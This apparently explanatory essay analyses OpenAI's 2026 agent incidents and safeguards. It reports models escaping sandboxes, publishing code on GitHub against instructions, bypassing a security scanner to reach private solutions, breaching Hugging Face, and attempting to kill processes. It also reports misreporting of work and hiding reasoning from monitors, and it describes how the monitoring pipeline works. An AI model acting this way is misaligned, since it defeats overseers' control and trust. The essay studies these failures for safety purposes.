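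In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a substantial improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules required submitting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then published its submission.

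Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, possibly because they lacked the persistence or skill to get past it rather than because they were more willing to respect the limit. A developer who tested those models would have seen no violation and might have concluded that they were safe on this task.

The publication itself caused little harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a customer's medical file.

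In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system running the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model took a series of steps to get past it. OpenAI presents this as an example of how each step can look acceptable on its own even though nobody would approve the result.

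That description fits an automatic system that checks the form of each action better than it fits a human reviewer. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A person who read those comments could have objected well before the last step. The case is therefore stronger evidence against approving actions without their context than against reviewing steps in general. A model that did not state its purpose would be harder to catch.

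The sequence resembles multi-step reward hacking, since the early steps were useful only because of later ones. MONA's remedy is to train each step on foreseeable approval. That would be relevant only if the model had learned the behaviour from rewards for later success, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it had.

OpenAI paused use of the model and made four kinds of changes:

1. It turned the observed failures into new tests.
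2. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
3. It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has checked it.
4. It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason. In another, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

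OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but it covers only a short period of limited internal use. The replay also used failures that had helped shape the safeguards, so it shows less about new kinds of failure.

### Remembering instructions in long runs

OpenAI also reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. After OpenAI trained the long-running model specifically to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. Of OpenAI's findings about this model, this one is the most relevant to what training with single responses can achieve.

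Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a two-day job not to change the customer database. Training on single responses may have taught the agent to obey such an instruction when it appears just above the request. By the second day, thousands of tool calls separate the instruction from the next action, and the agent may have replaced much of its early context with a summary. If the instruction no longer affects its choices, the agent can damage the database even though it still generally follows instructions. A rater comparing two possible next actions might also overlook the instruction.

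In this situation, the agent needs to behave well on short tasks, but it also has to remember the instruction throughout a long run, and short tasks give it few chances to learn this. OpenAI's result suggests that developers can train this skill directly, and that some apparent misalignment in long runs happens because the agent forgets the instruction.

Forgetting can't explain every case, since the model that worked around the scanner knew it was doing so. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model that made the GitHub submission had forgotten the instruction about Slack or had decided that the contest's rules took priority. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give an agent the same long task twice, repeating the user's restrictions every hundred steps in one version. If the violations disappear in that version, the agent had probably forgotten the restrictions. If they continue,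 better memory won't be enough to prevent them.

OpenAI published no figures for how much the training helped or how long the runs were. It introduced the training together with the new monitor, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the good behaviour after access was restored. An agent can also remember an instruction and apply it too broadly. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, an agent that had been told not to send Slack messages disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

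### Later incidents and findings

The most serious incident of the year also began with agents trying to complete a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI's internal tests found a problem with another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before users did, and the company cancelled its release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the company cancelled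 the release because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity with its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Again, the developers knew about the incident when they built the safeguards, so a new incident in September was a better test. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that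 OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring, which works in several stages. For most activity, classifiers that need little compute first check for suspicious patterns inside the model. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the transcripts from the whole run. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first stage to the next reviewer. If a misbehaving agent produced 50 pieces of activity that passed, there is a 92% chance that the reviewer would receive at least one. But that piece might look harmless by itself, so random checks work best when the reviewer can also see what came before.

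Newer models may be harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for two models that OpenAI released after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at hiding things from monitors that read its reasoning. A monitor that also sees the model's actions is less vulnerable to this.

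### What the incidents show about RLHF

None of these failures can be blamed on RLHF alone. GPT-4o's rewards included checks for correctness as well as users' preferences. OpenAI doesn't describe how it trained the long-running model, but the company's agents also learn from rewards for completing tasks successfully. Rewarding a model for solving hard problems could teach it persistence, which helps an agent get around a sandbox's restrictions as well as finish a difficult proof. Preference training might have reduced this behaviour without eliminating it, or had little effect.

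OpenAI points out that when a product's safeguards block harmful actions, observers can't see what the model would have done without them. Reports from real use can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Researchers can switch the safeguards off in a test to study the model itself, but failures may be more common in such a test than in the product.

Rare failures also take a long time to appear in real use, and monitors may miss some of them. OpenAI says that models are hard to compare because users and tasks change, and that its employees' work may not resemble other people's. It is still extending its tests to longer interactions. It also uses auditing agents to search for unusual failures, and they have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a search is good at finding possible failures but doesn't measure how often they will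 happen, because the auditors keep changing the situation until something goes wrong.

OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because they treated some of the test warnings as part of a puzzle. This complicates the usual worry that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though the failure rates they measured didn't carry over directly to real use.

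### Combining training, containment and monitoring

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need a safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls the idea an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

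The proposal has three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out:

- **Alignment training** should avoid rewarding hacks. Developers would check their training tasks for exploitable flaws, have graders penalise attempts to cheat, and track whether models recognise tests. The graders wouldn't see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions.
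- **Containment** limits what a model can reach. Developers would repeatedly have partly trained models attack the sandbox and the systems around it, then repair the weaknesses they find.
- **Monitoring** should detect harmful actions during training, alert a person and pause the run before damage occurs. Records of what agents did would go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

Under OpenAI's proposed training safety principles, several senior managers could each veto a run, and a run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. thezvi considers the proposal far better than current practice but would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if something stopped it, which would include the command that failed only because it timed out.

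As with the program that checked for wrongful deletions, combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. So a safety case needs evidence about how the safeguards fail together, as well as each one's success rate.

OpenAI expects monitoring to become more difficult. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI's further proposal that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability level. For the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

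The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI said that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and that it now favoured training its most advanced models without live internet access. Internet access is easier to remove in training than in use. Developers can train a travel-booking agent on a simulated airline website, but booking a real flight requires internet access and a way to pay.
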